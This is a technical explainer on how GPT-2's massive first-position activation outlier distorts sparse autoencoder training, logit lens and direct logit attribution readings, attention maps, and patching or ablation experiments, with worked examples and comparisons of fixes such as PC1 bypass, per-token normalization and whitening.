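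The outlier also distorts the dataset-wide constant c. With one vector of length 3,000 and 127 of length 65, c is about 273, so ordinary vectors have length 0.24 after rescaling instead of 1. Using the median length, or averaging only over later positions, avoids this.

Delisle and Tan tested dataset-wide scaling on Pythia-1.4B crosscoders, which are SAEs that rebuild two activation vectors from one shared set of features. They divided each input by its root mean square length across the dataset, and ranked features by their effect on reconstruction error, not next-token loss. When both inputs were copies of the same activations, only 2.0% of the 50 most important features recurred in another run, even with a separate scale for each output. Removing PC1 from both inputs raised this to 91.3%, compared with 3.3% when a random direction was removed.

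### Why the scale of the inputs matters

Scale matters for an SAE with an L1 penalty because the two parts of its loss grow at different rates. Suppose every activation becomes s times larger, and the SAE's biases and coefficients grow by the same factor. The loss becomes

s²‖x − x̂‖² + λs‖z‖₁ = s²(‖x − x̂‖² + (λ/s)‖z‖₁)

Multiplying the activations by s multiplies the squared error by s² but the penalty only by s. Training on the scaled activations with penalty coefficient λ is therefore equivalent to training on the original ones with coefficient λ/s. Dividing the data by 273 instead of 65 makes the same nominal coefficient about four times as strong.

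The same imbalance exists between tokens. An L1 penalty reduces the activation of a single aligned feature by a fixed amount, λ/2, which matters less on longer vectors. With λ = 5, the reduction is negligible on a first-position vector but about 4% on an ordinary vector of length 65. On a vector of length 1, the feature would stay at zero.

*Normalizing Sparse Autoencoders*, a LessWrong post, describes a related problem between layers. When its author trained SAEs on several layers at once, some layers had on the order of 100 active features per token and others on the order of 10. The activations also differed in length between layers, and the post concludes that the standard SAE isn't robust to such differences. It also predicts that L1 shrinkage will be more evident for long inputs, but for a single aligned feature, the relative shrinkage is smaller when the input is longer.

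Penalty coefficients are therefore hard to reuse across projects. Delisle and Tan needed L1 coefficients of 0.73 for Llama-3.1-8B, 5.1 for GPT-2 and 11.9 for Gemma-2-9B to get about 50 to 75 active features from ReLU SAEs. Activation scale is an obvious reason for these differences, though probably not the only one.

The loss also penalises the feature more heavily if it averages the squared error over d coordinates instead of summing it. A coefficient c then reduces the feature by cd/2 instead of c/2, which is 768 times as much for GPT-2.

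TopK has no penalty to retune, but scale can still affect how well it trains. Adam moves each parameter by roughly the learning rate at each step, however large the gradient is. With Delisle and Tan's learning rate of 0.0003 and 20,000 steps, a bias that starts at zero can move only about 6. That is plenty for inputs of length 1 but restrictive when coefficients are in the hundreds or thousands.

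### Per-token normalization in published GPT-2 SAEs

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained their GPT-2 SAEs on layer 8 with sequences of 64 tokens. They subtracted the coordinate mean from each activation and scaled the result to length 1, both before encoding and before calculating reconstruction errors. The first position therefore had about the same weight in their loss as any other.

This is almost the same calculation as GPT-2's layer normalization. The length of a centred vector is ‖x − m‖ = √768 σ, where σ is the standard deviation of its coordinates, so

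(x − m)/‖x − m‖ = n/√768

where n is the normalized vector before the learned scale and shift. The SAE's input is thus proportional to what the next block reads from the stream. This is a good reason to choose per-token scaling for an SAE meant to explain what later layers respond to.

*Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (Ge, Zhu et al., 2024) instead scaled GPT-2's activations to a length of √768, about 27.7. If the coordinate mean is zero, as it is in a model that TransformerLens has centred, the result is exactly n. The paper's SAEs had 24,576 features and were trained on a billion tokens of OpenWebText, using the first 256 tokens of each sequence. The paper also divided the reconstruction loss by a measure of how much the output varied across its coordinates.

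A fixed scale let Ge and colleagues use the same L1 coefficient, 0.00008, for all their residual-stream SAEs, and 0.00012 for their attention-output SAEs. It also keeps absolute thresholds consistent across positions. After training, Ge and colleagues removed any feature whose coefficient never reached 1, which is about 3.6% of an input's length. On raw GPT-2 activations, a feature coefficient of 1 would be 1.5% of an ordinary vector's length but only 0.03% of a first-position vector's.

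Normalizing the inputs doesn't stop the L1 penalty from shrinking coefficients. Ge and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the decoder and a separate multiplier for each feature, using only the reconstruction error and leaving the encoder fixed. Gao and colleagues measured the shrinkage by holding a trained SAE's decoder and its choice of active features fixed, then solving for the best coefficients. The coefficients tended to rise in ReLU SAEs trained with an L1 penalty but not in TopK SAEs.

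To put a reconstruction back into GPT-2, the user has to reverse the scaling with two numbers saved for each token:

x̂ = ‖x − m‖ · (SAE output) + m

If the coordinates are not centred, the length alone is enough to undo the rescaling. In OpenAI's example code for its GPT-2 SAEs, the encoder returns an extra object called `info` for this purpose, and the decoder needs it along with the feature coefficients.

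Forgetting this step would damage the model, but the damage would be easy to miss at first. The next layer normalization would rescale a vector of length 1 almost correctly, so the next attention layer would receive nearly the right input. But that layer's output would then be added to a vector far shorter than those GPT-2 was trained with, so it would far outweigh the earlier layers' contributions.

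Per-token scaling also changes what a reconstruction score measures. Delisle and Tan found that, for the same OpenAI GPT-2 SAE, content FVU was 10.9 times total FVU in the original activation space but only 1.03 times in the normalized space. Without the very long vectors, PC1 holds only about 3% of the variance, so reconstructing it well no longer keeps total FVU low when errors in the other directions are large. The two OpenAI SAEs they evaluated, with about 32,000 and 128,000 features, had normalized total FVUs of 0.177 and 0.146. These figures are not comparable with a total FVU of 0.004 from an SAE scored on raw activations.

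The ratio of 10.9 is also lower than the roughly 32 for Delisle and Tan's own GPT-2 SAEs. One likely reason is that OpenAI's training objective does not give extra weight to reconstructing the outlier precisely. When the scaling is reversed, a relative error of 2% on a first-position vector becomes an error of 60, nearly the length of an ordinary vector. Layer normalization makes that error about as harmless as a 2% error anywhere else, but the error has a large effect on a score based on raw activations. This explanation is tentative because the layers and dictionary sizes also differ.

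### Removing PC1 and adding it back

PC1 bypass leaves the lengths alone and takes one direction out of the SAE's task. Delisle and Tan carried it out as follows:

1. Calculate the mean μ of the training activations.
2. Subtract μ and find the unit vector v along PC1. Delisle and Tan estimated v from the first 50,000 of their five million activations.
3. For each activation, calculate its PC1 coefficient, p = v·(x − μ).
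4. Train the SAE on what remains, q = x − μ − pv.
5. When using the SAE, add the removed parts back: x̂ = μ + b + Dz + pv.

In the simplified example with μ = 0 and v = (1, 0), a first-position vector (3000, 20) has p = 3000, and the SAE receives (0, 20). The ordinary vector (39, 52) has p = 39 and becomes (0, 52). Bypass therefore removes part of the ordinary vectors too, though a much smaller share in GPT-2, where v is one direction out of 768 instead of one out of two.

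The fifth step is essential because GPT-2 relies on the outlier. When Delisle and Tan replaced p with its overall average at every position, without inserting an SAE, GPT-2's next-token loss rose from 3.929 to 4.728. Removing a random direction raised it only to 3.938.

The decoder can also write along v, but training discourages this because the target has no component in that direction. On test data, almost all of the total error lies outside PC1.

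Bypass helps most at positions with outliers, where the features that a standard SAE uses to rebuild PC1 can represent other things instead. The average squared error outside PC1 falls from 247 to 106 at these positions, but only from 576 to 565 at ordinary ones. Ordinary positions still account for 84% of the total improvement because they make up 98.6% of the data.

Part of the improvement from bypass comes from storing an extra number, the PC1 coefficient. On 200,000 test tokens, the standard SAE had a content FVU of 0.1406, while bypass with 64 active features had 0.1375. When Delisle and Tan limited bypass to 63 active features plus the PC1 coefficient, its content FVU was 0.1382, which keeps 75% of the gain.

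Removing principal components beyond the first brings no consistent benefit. In Pythia-160M, Delisle and Tan found that removing PC1 raised the share of the top 50 features that recurred from 4% to 86%. Removing two components gave 90%, five gave 84% and twenty gave 74%. Bypass is also of little use at a layer where PC1 doesn't dominate. At the last block of Pythia-1.4B, where PC1 accounts for 11% of the variance, 96% of the top 50 features recurred without bypass and 92% with it.

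### Whitening every direction

Whitening rotates the activations onto their principal components, then divides each component by roughly its standard deviation. Delisle and Tan used

y = (x − μ)V diag((λᵢ + ε)^(−1/2)), with ε = 0.0001 λ₁

where the columns of V are the principal components and λᵢ is the variance along component i. The constant ε keeps the method from greatly magnifying directions that have almost no variance.

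The outlier also affects ε, because ε is proportional to λ₁. In GPT-2, λ₁ is about 97% of the total variance, so ε is about 0.01% of it. The other 767 components share the remaining 3%, an average of about 0.004% each. Since ε is more than twice that average, whitening gives a component of average variance a new variance of about 0.3, compared with 1 for PC1. The whitening is only partial, but it is enough that the outlier is no longer unusually large. If one vector in 71 is an outlier, its coordinate along PC1 becomes about √70, or 8.4, while ordinary whitened vectors have a typical length of up to 15.

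Reversing the transformation requires μ, V and the variances, which are the same for every token. Whitening therefore stores nothing extra per token.

Features learned from whitened activations also need to be converted back to the original space before they are compared or used as directions in GPT-2. The reverse transformation stretches PC1 about 84 times more than a component of average variance, so a feature that barely points along PC1 in the whitened space can point mostly along it in the original space. Applying an alignment threshold or cosine similarity to the whitened decoder would therefore give misleading results.

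Whitening also changes the training goal, so that errors in low-variance directions count for more than under ordinary squared error and errors along PC1 count for much less. Delisle and Tan cite earlier work in which whitening made SAE features better at predicting labelled concepts but reduced reconstruction accuracy.

### Leaving aligned features out of the ranking

Someone with an existing SAE can improve its feature ranking without retraining. Delisle and Tan exclude every feature with a PC1 alignment of at least 0.01, which removes the tiles, and then rank the rest.

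In GPT-2, the rule excludes 2.26% of the active dictionary, or about 67 features per SAE. A random direction in 768 dimensions would reach this alignment only about once in 180 cases, so few of the exclusions should be accidental. Like the original ranking, the rule works on any SAE with a public decoder, provided the user has enough activations to estimate v.

| GPT-2 SAE and ranking | Top 50 that recur | Whole dictionary | Average rise in loss from removing one top-50 feature |
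|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, all features ranked | 5.5% | 46.6% | 0.0966 |
| Standard, aligned features excluded | 77.5% | 46.6% | 0.0130 |
| PC1 bypass | 73.0% | 44.3% | 0.0141 |

The difference between 73.0% and 77.5% is not meaningful. The 95% interval for bypass runs from 69.5% to 78.5% and accounts only for variation in which articles were used for the ranking. In a separate experiment with ten seeds, bypass gave 65.4%, while a standard SAE gave 70.0% when the ranking left out the first position. All three approaches solve the ranking problem about equally well.

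The new top features have much smaller effects than the tiles they replace, as expected, since most of a tile's apparent importance comes from breaking a cancellation. Delisle and Tan also checked whether these features were more useful for changing GPT-2's behaviour. They chose five features from each top 50 and copied their coefficients from a sentence with a singular subject to one with a plural subject, or the reverse. They counted the test as a success if GPT-2 switched between "is" and "are", but didn't switch when the copied coefficients came from a sentence in which only a different noun had changed.

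The standard top 50 never succeeded. The top 50 without aligned features succeeded in 9.0% of cases and the bypass top 50 in 7.1%, with single seeds ranging from about 2% to 18%. These rates are low, but they indicate that the revised rankings find features with a specific grammatical role that the original ranking missed.

Excluding features from a ranking doesn't change the SAE, so tiles still make up most of the active features at the first position and reconstruction is unchanged.

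### How the methods compare on GPT-2

In the experiment that included their norm-filtered SAEs, Delisle and Tan also trained GPT-2 SAEs with each kind of preprocessing. They reversed the preprocessing before evaluation and averaged the results over three seeds. Their "unit norm" method subtracts the dataset mean from each vector before dividing by its length. "Coordinate norm" also subtracts the mean across each vector's coordinates, which makes it closer to OpenAI's method.

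| Method | Active features allowed | Extra numbers per token | Content FVU | Next-token loss after splicing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 64 | 0 | 0.1365 | 4.114 |
| PC1 bypass | 64 | 1 | 0.1332 | 4.114 |
| PC1 bypass, matched budget | 63 | 1 | 0.1343 | 4.116 |
| Unit norm | 64 | 1 | 0.1380 | 4.129 |
| Coordinate norm | 64 | 2 | 0.1382 | 4.129 |
| Coordinate norm and bypass | 63 | 3 | 0.1465 | 4.161 |
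| Whitening | 64 | 0 | 0.1343 | 4.136 |

Most of these differences are small. Apart from the combined method, content FVU varies by less than 4% and next-token loss by about 0.02. Other choices had larger effects in the ten-seed experiment: doubling the number of features reduced content FVU from 0.149 to 0.131, and doubling the number of active features reduced it to 0.113.

Unit norm probably gives slightly worse results because training and evaluation use different measures of error. Per-token scaling trains the SAE to minimise each token's relative error, but the table reports absolute error, in which longer vectors count for more. An evaluation that weighted all tokens equally might favour unit norm.

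The whitened SAE reconstructs the directions outside PC1 slightly better than the standard SAE, but its total FVU is higher (0.0049 compared with 0.0043). These figures imply that about 13% of its error lies along PC1, where the standard SAE has almost none. This PC1 error may contribute to the whitened SAE's higher next-token loss.

Combining coordinate normalization with bypass gave the worst result in the table, even though it stores three extra numbers per token. The experiment doesn't show why the combination is clearly worse than either method alone. Per-token scaling has already removed PC1's dominance, so bypass has little left to correct, but that would explain only a lack of improvement.

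It is unclear whether bypass improves GPT-2's predictions. In this comparison, which used 64 validation sequences, the loss was almost the same with the bypass SAE as with the standard SAE. In another test, with 256 sequences but only one seed, inserting the standard SAE raised GPT-2's loss by 0.081 and inserting the bypass SAE raised it by 0.074, a difference of only 0.007, or 8.3%.

The benefit is much greater in some other models. In Qwen-2.5-7B, bypass with a matched budget reduced content FVU from 0.323 to 0.202, and whitening reduced it to 0.196. Per-token scaling worked worse in Qwen than in GPT-2. Coordinate normalization raised content FVU by about 1% in GPT-2 but by 47% in Qwen.

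For GPT-2, the strongest argument for retraining with bypass is therefore that it makes the top features more reproducible. The improvement also occurs with other training objectives. With bypass, the share of the top 50 features that recurred rose from 17.5% to 64.0% for BatchTopK, from 11.5% to 66.5% for JumpReLU and from 11.0% to 92.0% for gated SAEs. It stayed at 100% for ReLU with an L1 penalty. With a small penalty on the coefficients (β = 0.1), 91.9% of the top 50 recurred in a TopK SAE with bypass, compared with 52.1% without it.

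The dictionary as a whole doesn't become more reproducible, as the recurring share falls slightly from 46.6% to 44.3%. Delisle and Tan also trained simple classifiers on 20 features for tasks such as sentiment and news topic, and average accuracy changed by −0.3 percentage points, with an interval that included zero. They did not report reproducibility for SAEs trained with unit norm or whitening, so it is unclear whether those methods improve the rankings as much as bypass does.

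Bypass doesn't correct total FVU either. After the PC1 component is added back, the bypass SAE has a total FVU of 0.004 and a content FVU of 0.13.

### The coefficient outside the dictionary

With PC1 bypass, the spliced model receives the coefficient p directly from the original activation at every token, so the SAE's features don't explain everything the model uses. Per-token scaling has a similar gap, because the saved length also comes from outside the dictionary.

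In GPT-2, the PC1 coefficient contains little information about the text. Delisle and Tan trained classifiers on activation vectors for four text-classification tasks. Average accuracy was 80.02% with PC1 and 80.04% without it. A classifier given only the PC1 coefficient reached 38.19%, not far above guessing.

They also tried to predict several other quantities from p alone. It explained 0% of the variance in how common the current token is, 5.7% of the variance in GPT-2's uncertainty about the next token, and 17.0% of the variance in the logarithm of the token's position. Removing PC1 from the full activation reduced the share explained for position from 98.8% to 82.6%, which makes sense because PC1 mainly separates the first position from the others.

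When Delisle and Tan replaced p in GPT-2 with its average at the same position in other texts, next-token loss rose only from 3.929 to 3.933, because p depends mostly on position. A bypass SAE for GPT-2 could therefore probably store one number per position and take almost nothing from the original activation, though they didn't test this with an SAE in place. The replacement fails in Qwen-2.5-7B, where it raised the loss from 2.578 to 4.437.

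## Logit lens and direct logit attribution with a first-position outlier

The outlier also affects methods that analyse GPT-2 without an SAE. Two common ones convert the residual stream into scores for possible next tokens. The logit lens estimates what GPT-2 would predict if it stopped after a given block, and direct logit attribution divides the final score among the model's components. At GPT-2's first position, both can give large, stable results that depend little on the text. At later positions the residual vectors have ordinary lengths, so the outlier matters mainly for attention maps and for averages that include the first position.

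### How the two methods work

The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in *interpreting GPT* (2020). The lens applies GPT-2's last two steps, the final layer normalization (LN) and the unembedding matrix W_U, to the residual vector h after an earlier block:

lens(h) = LN(h)W_U

Nostalgebraist found that early blocks in the largest GPT-2 gave nonsense or shallow guesses, such as a word of the right part of speech, and that later blocks gradually approached the final prediction.

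Direct logit attribution (DLA) uses the fact that the final residual vector r is the sum of the embeddings and the outputs of every attention layer and MLP. The contribution of a component with output c to the logit of token t is

DLA(c, t) = (c − mean of c)/σ · w_t

where σ is the standard deviation of r and w_t is the token's column of the unembedding, with the learned scale γ folded in. Because σ is the same for every component, the contributions add up to the logit, apart from a constant.

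However, removing a component would change σ. The direct effect accounts for this because it is the change in the logit after subtracting c from r and recomputing the normalization. Baroni and colleagues compared direct logit attribution with the direct effect for every attention head in GPT-2 small, on 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens. The average difference was 49% of the average direct effect (95% interval: 30% to 66%). The difference was zero in their version of the model without layer normalization.

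The first position probably explains little of that 49%. It is only one position in 512, so the error there would have to be about 250 times the average direct effect to account for all of it. DLA is therefore a rough approximation on ordinary text too. The comparison also covered only attention heads, whereas the outlier in GPT-2 small comes from an MLP.

### Why the lens reading barely moves at the first position

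If a block adds an update of length 50 at right angles to a residual vector of length r, the vector turns by arctan(50/r). Layer normalization then rescales the result to a length of √768, or about 27.7, if the coordinates have a mean of zero and the learned scale is left out.

| Length before the update | Angle turned | Distance the normalized vector moves |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 26.6° | 12.7 |
| 3,000 | 1.0° | 0.46 |

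The same update moves the normalized vector about 28 times less at the first position than at other positions. In GPT-2 small, the logit lens output at the first position should therefore stay almost constant from the block where the outlier appears until the last block, which removes most of the outlier. On a plot of predictions by layer, this could look like an early, confident prediction that changes at the end.

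The lens output at the first position would also be nearly the same for every text. If coordinate 447 supplies almost all of the vector's length, its normalized value is close to 27.7 or −27.7, and normalization shrinks the rest of the vector from a typical length of about 65 to about 0.6. The lens then mostly lists the tokens with the largest unembedding weights on coordinate 447, or those with the most negative weights if the coordinate is negative.

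The learned scale γ can change this list's influence because it multiplies coordinate 447 before the unembedding. The plots in *interpreting GPT* use activations after normalization but before this learned transformation, while many later versions of the lens include it. Two lens plots of the same first position can differ for this reason alone.

The evidence for a frozen reading in GPT-2 is indirect. The layer-by-layer plots from Sun and colleagues fit the calculation, but the original logit lens plots don't test it, because they show a passage from the middle of a text.

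### Large contributions that cancel

DLA has a different problem at the first position. An early MLP adds the outlier and the last block largely removes it, so the two make large contributions of opposite sign to any logit whose unembedding column has a component along the outlier's direction.

In a made-up example, an early MLP adds 3,000 along a direction v, and the last block subtracts 2,950. The final vector has a component of 50 along v and a total length of 277, so σ is 10. The token's unembedding column has a weight of 0.1 on v, and all other directions together contribute 5 to the logit. The v component contributes 50 × 0.1 / 10 = 0.5, so the model's actual logit is 5.5.

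| Part of the residual vector | DLA | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|
| Early MLP's outlier | +30.0 | +7.8 |
| Last block's cancellation | −29.5 | +2.3 |
| Everything else | +5.0 | Not calculated |

DLA overstates the early MLP's direct effect almost fourfold and gives the last block's effect the wrong sign. Without the last block's cancellation, the final vector would still have a component of 3,000 along v. The standard deviation would rise from 10 to about 109, and the other directions would contribute 0.5 to the logit instead of 5. The cancellation therefore raises this token's logit by keeping the standard deviation small.

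The logit lens would give a third figure for the same outlier. Applied right after the early MLP, where σ is about 108, it gives a contribution of 2.8 along v, whereas DLA gives 30 because it divides by the final σ of 10.

The actual terms in GPT-2 small could be much smaller. They depend on the unembedding weights for coordinates 138, 378 and 447, and on σ at the final normalization. If the last block removes only part of the outlier, σ stays larger and every contribution shrinks.

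Comparing two candidate tokens can remove much of the problem. The contribution to the difference between their logits uses w_a − w_b in place of w_t, so the large terms nearly cancel if both tokens have similar weights on the outlier's coordinates. Analysing only the last token in a prompt avoids these terms altogether, provided the prompt has more than one token.

### Averages that describe the first position

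Researchers often average a measurement over all positions to get one number per layer. For example, two unrelated texts of the same length might each have a first-position vector of 3,000v and later vectors that all have length 100. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that all the later vectors are perpendicular to one another and to v. We also assume that the early MLP contributes 30 to a logit at the first position, as before, and 0.1 at every other position.

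| Positions included | Mean norm | Cosine similarity of the two texts' average vectors | Early MLP's mean DLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 10 | 390 | 0.99 | 3.09 |
| All 128 | 123 | 0.88 | 0.33 |
| All 1,024 | 103 | 0.47 | 0.13 |
| All except the first | 100 | 0 | 0.10 |

For the 10-token texts, each average vector has a component of 3,000/10 = 300 along v. The sum of the nine other vectors has length √9 × 100 = 300, which averaging reduces to 30. The cosine similarity is therefore 300²/(300² + 30²), or 0.99, although the texts have nothing in common. Real activations at ordinary positions share some directions, so the true similarity would not be exactly zero.

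The outlier distorts averages over positions most on short prompts, which researchers often use for lens and attribution plots. On a 10-token prompt, the mean norm would jump when the outlier appears and drop sharply when the last block removes it. A reader could conclude from this curve that GPT-2 processes all tokens in distinct stages, when most of the change happens at the first position.

According to Sun and colleagues, Timkey and van Schijndel found that a few coordinates in GPT-2's penultimate layer dominate several standard measures of similarity between word representations. Delisle and Tan compare this to the effect of PC1 on SAE scores.

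Dropping the first position should correct most of these averages in GPT-2 small, though not in models such as Qwen-2.5-7B that also have outliers at later positions. Medians over positions are also safer than means.

### What attention to the first position moves

The outlier reaches later positions through attention. Ran-Milo and colleagues found that the first position receives 56.3% of attention on average, so on a plot of attention weights it looks like the main source of information for most heads.

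An attention head multiplies each attention weight by a value vector, so a small weight on a long vector can contribute more than a large weight on a short one. *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) found that tokens with little attention in GPT-2 can have much longer value vectors. In its example, a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 20 contributes a length of 2, twice as much as a weight of 1 on a vector of length 1.

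*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) proposes measuring the length of each weighted vector instead. For a head in GPT-2, a normalized version of this measure is

Aᵢⱼ = αᵢⱼ‖vⱼW_O‖ / Σₖ αᵢₖ‖vₖW_O‖

where αᵢⱼ is the attention from position i to position j, vⱼ is the value vector and W_O is the head's output matrix. This is value-weighted attention.

If the first position gets 56.3% of the attention and all the transformed value vectors are equally long, its value-weighted share is also 56.3%. The share falls to 39% if the first position's vector is half as long as the others, and to 11% if it is a tenth as long.

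The evidence that GPT-2's first-position value vectors are short is limited because Dial measured them on short prompts. The GPT-2 plots in *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* are consistent with Dial's finding, but they do not isolate the first position because they combine tokens from all layers, heads and texts. The paper also reports no change in performance when a GPT-2 model was trained with value vectors of equal length. This suggests that a model can do without a short value vector at the sink, but it does not show how the original GPT-2 uses one.

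Even a long value vector at the first position may carry no information about the text. Each head's attention weights sum to one, so its output before W_O can be written as

Σⱼ αᵢⱼvⱼ = v₀ + Σⱼ₌₁ αᵢⱼ(vⱼ − v₀)

where v₀ is the value vector at index 0 and the second sum runs over the later positions. If every text starts with the same BOS token, v₀ is a constant. Everything that varies with the text comes from the second term, through the later positions' value vectors and the weights they receive.

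Value-weighted attention can show a large share for the first position when its value vector v₀ is long but constant. Sun and colleagues found a constant contribution of this kind in LLaMA2-7B. The measure also depends on whether the software has folded the value biases out of the value vectors, and it ignores cancellation between vectors that point in opposite directions.

Deleting the first column of an attention map and rescaling the rest would make a head that puts 95% of its attention on the first position look as active as one that puts 5% there. It is better to leave the other weights unchanged and report the first position's weight separately.

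### Whether the tuned lens corrects the outlier

The logit lens assumes that every layer represents information in the form the final layer uses. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, replace this assumption with a trained correction for each layer ℓ:

tuned lens(h) = LN(A_ℓh + b_ℓ)W_U

Training adjusts the matrix A_ℓ and the vector b_ℓ so that the resulting prediction matches the model's final prediction as closely as possible. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two predictions, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The language model's weights stay fixed.

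The tuned lens addresses problems with the logit lens that are unrelated to the first position. Belrose and colleagues found that the logit lens works reasonably well on GPT-2 but systematically favours some tokens in GPT-Neo-2.7B. In OPT-125M, its top prediction is often the input token. The tuned lens was less biased and predicted the next token better.

The training procedure gives the first position no special treatment. The loss formula makes no exception for it, and the data consist of documents joined and split into chunks of equal length. Unlike an SAE's squared error, this loss doesn't grow with the length of the activation vector, so the outlier cannot dominate training. With 2,048-token chunks, each training step would contain about 128 first positions among 262,144 tokens. GPT-2 accepts at most 1,024 tokens, so the share would be at least twice as large, but still only about 0.1%.

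A lens that predicts poorly at the first position could therefore still have a low average loss. If its loss there were 10 higher than elsewhere, the average would rise by only about 0.01 over 1,024 positions, but by 1 over a 10-token prompt.

The two parts of the correction also affect the outlier differently. A vector b_ℓ of length 50 turns a first-position vector by at most about one degree, just as a block's update does. The matrix A_ℓ could remove the outlier by shrinking the component along its direction, v. Multiplying that component by 0.02 would reduce a length of 3,000 to 60. This would lose little information at other positions of GPT-2 small, where activations vary little along v. A user can easily test whether the released GPT-2 lenses do this by applying A_ℓ to v and measuring the length of the result.

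Belrose and colleagues discuss outlier coordinates as one reason the logit lens may fail. In Pythia 12B, layer 4 introduces two that dominate the covariance of the activations. When the researchers removed these coordinates to compare layers, the remaining differences grew smoothly with depth. They kept the coordinates when training the lens. Lenses transferred less well from a layer with these outliers to a layer without them than in the opposite direction, which suggests that the trained correction partly depends on the outliers.

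### Checks before trusting a plot

1. Plot σ at every position for the layers in question, and mark any position where it is several times the median. Note whether the software added a BOS token.
2. Recalculate every average without the first position. If the result changes noticeably, report the two parts separately.
3. For a lens plot that includes the first position, replace coordinates 138, 378 and 447 there with their averages at later positions, then apply the lens again. If the top tokens change completely, the original reading mostly reflected the outlier.
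4. For DLA, confirm that the contributions and the constant add up to the model's logit. Then divide the sum of their absolute values by the absolute value of their sum. In the worked example this ratio is 64.5/5.5, or about 12. A ratio far above the median for other positions indicates heavy cancellation.
5. For the largest contributions, subtract the component from the final residual vector, recompute σ and compare the direct effect with DLA.
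6. Put value-weighted attention beside the raw attention map, and state whether the value vectors include their bias.
7. For a tuned lens, compare its prediction with GPT-2's final prediction separately at the first position and at later ones.

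## Patching, ablation and gradient attribution with a first-position outlier

Researchers test explanations of GPT-2 by changing an activation and measuring how the prediction changes. At the first position, the result depends heavily on what replaces the original vector. Substituting the vector from another prompt often changes nothing, while setting it to zero can disturb every later position. The choice of replacement also determines which SAE features look important.

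### How the methods work

Activation patching runs a model on two prompts, copies an activation from one run into the other, and measures the change in the output. The example code in *how to transformer mechanistic interpretability in 50 lines* saves the residual stream from one prompt and writes it into the run on another prompt, at position 5 just after block 6.

Ablation replaces an activation with something less specific to the text:

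- Zero ablation sets it to zero.
- Mean ablation uses its average over many texts.
- Resample ablation uses a value from a randomly chosen text.

Gradient attribution estimates such effects without a separate run for each activation. If L is the output of interest, such as the loss, and x′ is the replacement for x, then

L(x′) − L(x) ≈ (x′ − x)·∇L(x)

One forward and one backward pass give the gradient ∇L for every activation in the model. The estimated change in L from replacing an activation with zero is the negative of the gradient times the activation.

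### What each replacement does at the first position

If both prompts start with the same BOS token, the first-position vector is identical in the two runs at every layer, because it depends only on the first token. Patching that vector therefore changes nothing, and the gradient estimate is exactly zero because x′ − x = 0.

Patching measures only the effect of differences between two prompts, and at the first position there are none, so this result doesn't show whether GPT-2 needs that position. It is still a useful test of the code. An effect larger than rounding error means that the two sequences don't line up, perhaps because only one has a BOS token.

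Without a BOS token, patching index 0 swaps the first word of one text for that of the other and leaves the outlier nearly unchanged. Layer normalization shrinks the word's component of the vector, so the patch probably has little effect in the middle layers, even if the word matters to the answer. For the word to affect the answer, information about it would need to have reached later positions in the first few blocks. Putting a BOS token in front of both prompts is safer because the word of interest is then not at index 0.

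Zeroing the whole vector is much more disruptive. The next layer then receives only the normalization's learned shift β, which lacks the positional signal that attracts attention. Suppose a head gives the first position a weight of α, and let m be the weighted average of the other value vectors, using weights that sum to one. If the first position's weight falls to zero, the head's output changes from

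αv₀ + (1 − α)m to m

If v₀ is close to zero, the output becomes 1/(1 − α) times as long. That is 2.3 times as long at GPT-2's average α of 0.563, and 20 times for a head with α = 0.95. Because the change affects every later position, the first position can appear to hold information about the whole text.

In mean ablation, an average over all positions is a poor replacement for the activations at both the first position and the others. With 128 tokens, a first-position component of 3,000 adds 3,000/128, or about 23, to the average. Mean ablation then reduces that component from 3,000 to about 23 at the first position and adds about 23 at every position that had none. On 10-token prompts, the outlier dominates the average, so mean ablation would give every position a vector that points largely in the outlier's direction.

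Resampling from random positions has a similar problem. In a 128-token sequence, the first position receives an ordinary vector 127 times out of 128, and at least one later position receives an outlier 63% of the time.

The remedy is to calculate a separate mean for each position:

μₜ = average of xₜ over many texts

Resampling should likewise draw from the same position in another text. With 100 texts and ordinary vectors that vary by about 65, the mean for each position is typically off by about 6.5. If that is too noisy, using one mean for the first position and another for all the rest still keeps the outlier separate, though it ignores the smaller effects of GPT-2's other positional embeddings.

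| Replacement at index 0 | Same BOS token in every text | No BOS token |
|---|---|---|
| Vector from another prompt | No change | Swaps the first word, keeps the outlier |
| Zero | Removes the whole vector | Removes the whole vector |
| Mean over all positions | Removes most of the outlier | Removes most of the outlier and the first word |
| Mean for index 0 | No change | Removes what is specific to the first word |
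| Random vector from any position | Usually removes the outlier | Usually removes the outlier and the first word |

### Removing the massive activations

Sun and colleagues tested the importance of massive activations by changing them once, at the layer where they first appear, then running the rest of the model. In LLaMA2-7B, setting four of them to zero resulted in infinite perplexity (the exponential of the average next-token loss, so lower is better). Average accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning tests fell from 68.95% to 36.75%. Setting the same number of median-sized activations to zero did no harm. Replacing the massive activations with their averages also left performance almost unchanged, so Sun and colleagues concluded that these activations act as fixed but important biases.

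Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, repeated the experiment on a wider range of models. They calculated separate averages for the starting position and later positions. These are their perplexities on WikiText, with a BOS token unless the table indicates otherwise:

| Model | Original | Set to zero | Set to mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 30.42 | 30.57 | 30.42 |
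| GPT-2, no BOS | 30.22 | 30.21 | 30.21 |
| Phi-2 | 64.40 | 64.30 | 64.40 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 109.65 | 10.89 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 5.13 | 8,976.89 | 5.13 |
| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | 26,200,000 | 4.99 |

In GPT-2, the increase in perplexity from 30.42 to 30.57 corresponds to an increase of only 0.005 in next-token loss. Results on two other datasets were similar. GPT-2's massive activations are therefore nearly constant, as in the LLaMA models, but GPT-2 performs almost as well without them.

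Owen and colleagues found no clear property that separates the robust models from the fragile ones. They noticed a weak tendency for damage to be worse in models where massive activations appear suddenly, stay constant and then disappear suddenly. GPT-2 small seems to be an exception, since its outlier also rises abruptly in an early MLP.

One likely reason for GPT-2's robustness is that zeroing a few extreme coordinates doesn't remove the whole sink. The rest of the vector still carries a positional signal, and layer normalization shrinks it less once the outliers are gone. This fits Ran-Milo and colleagues' finding that most of the sink survives when the attention keys are computed without the three outlier coordinates. Setting the entire vector to zero could do much more damage.

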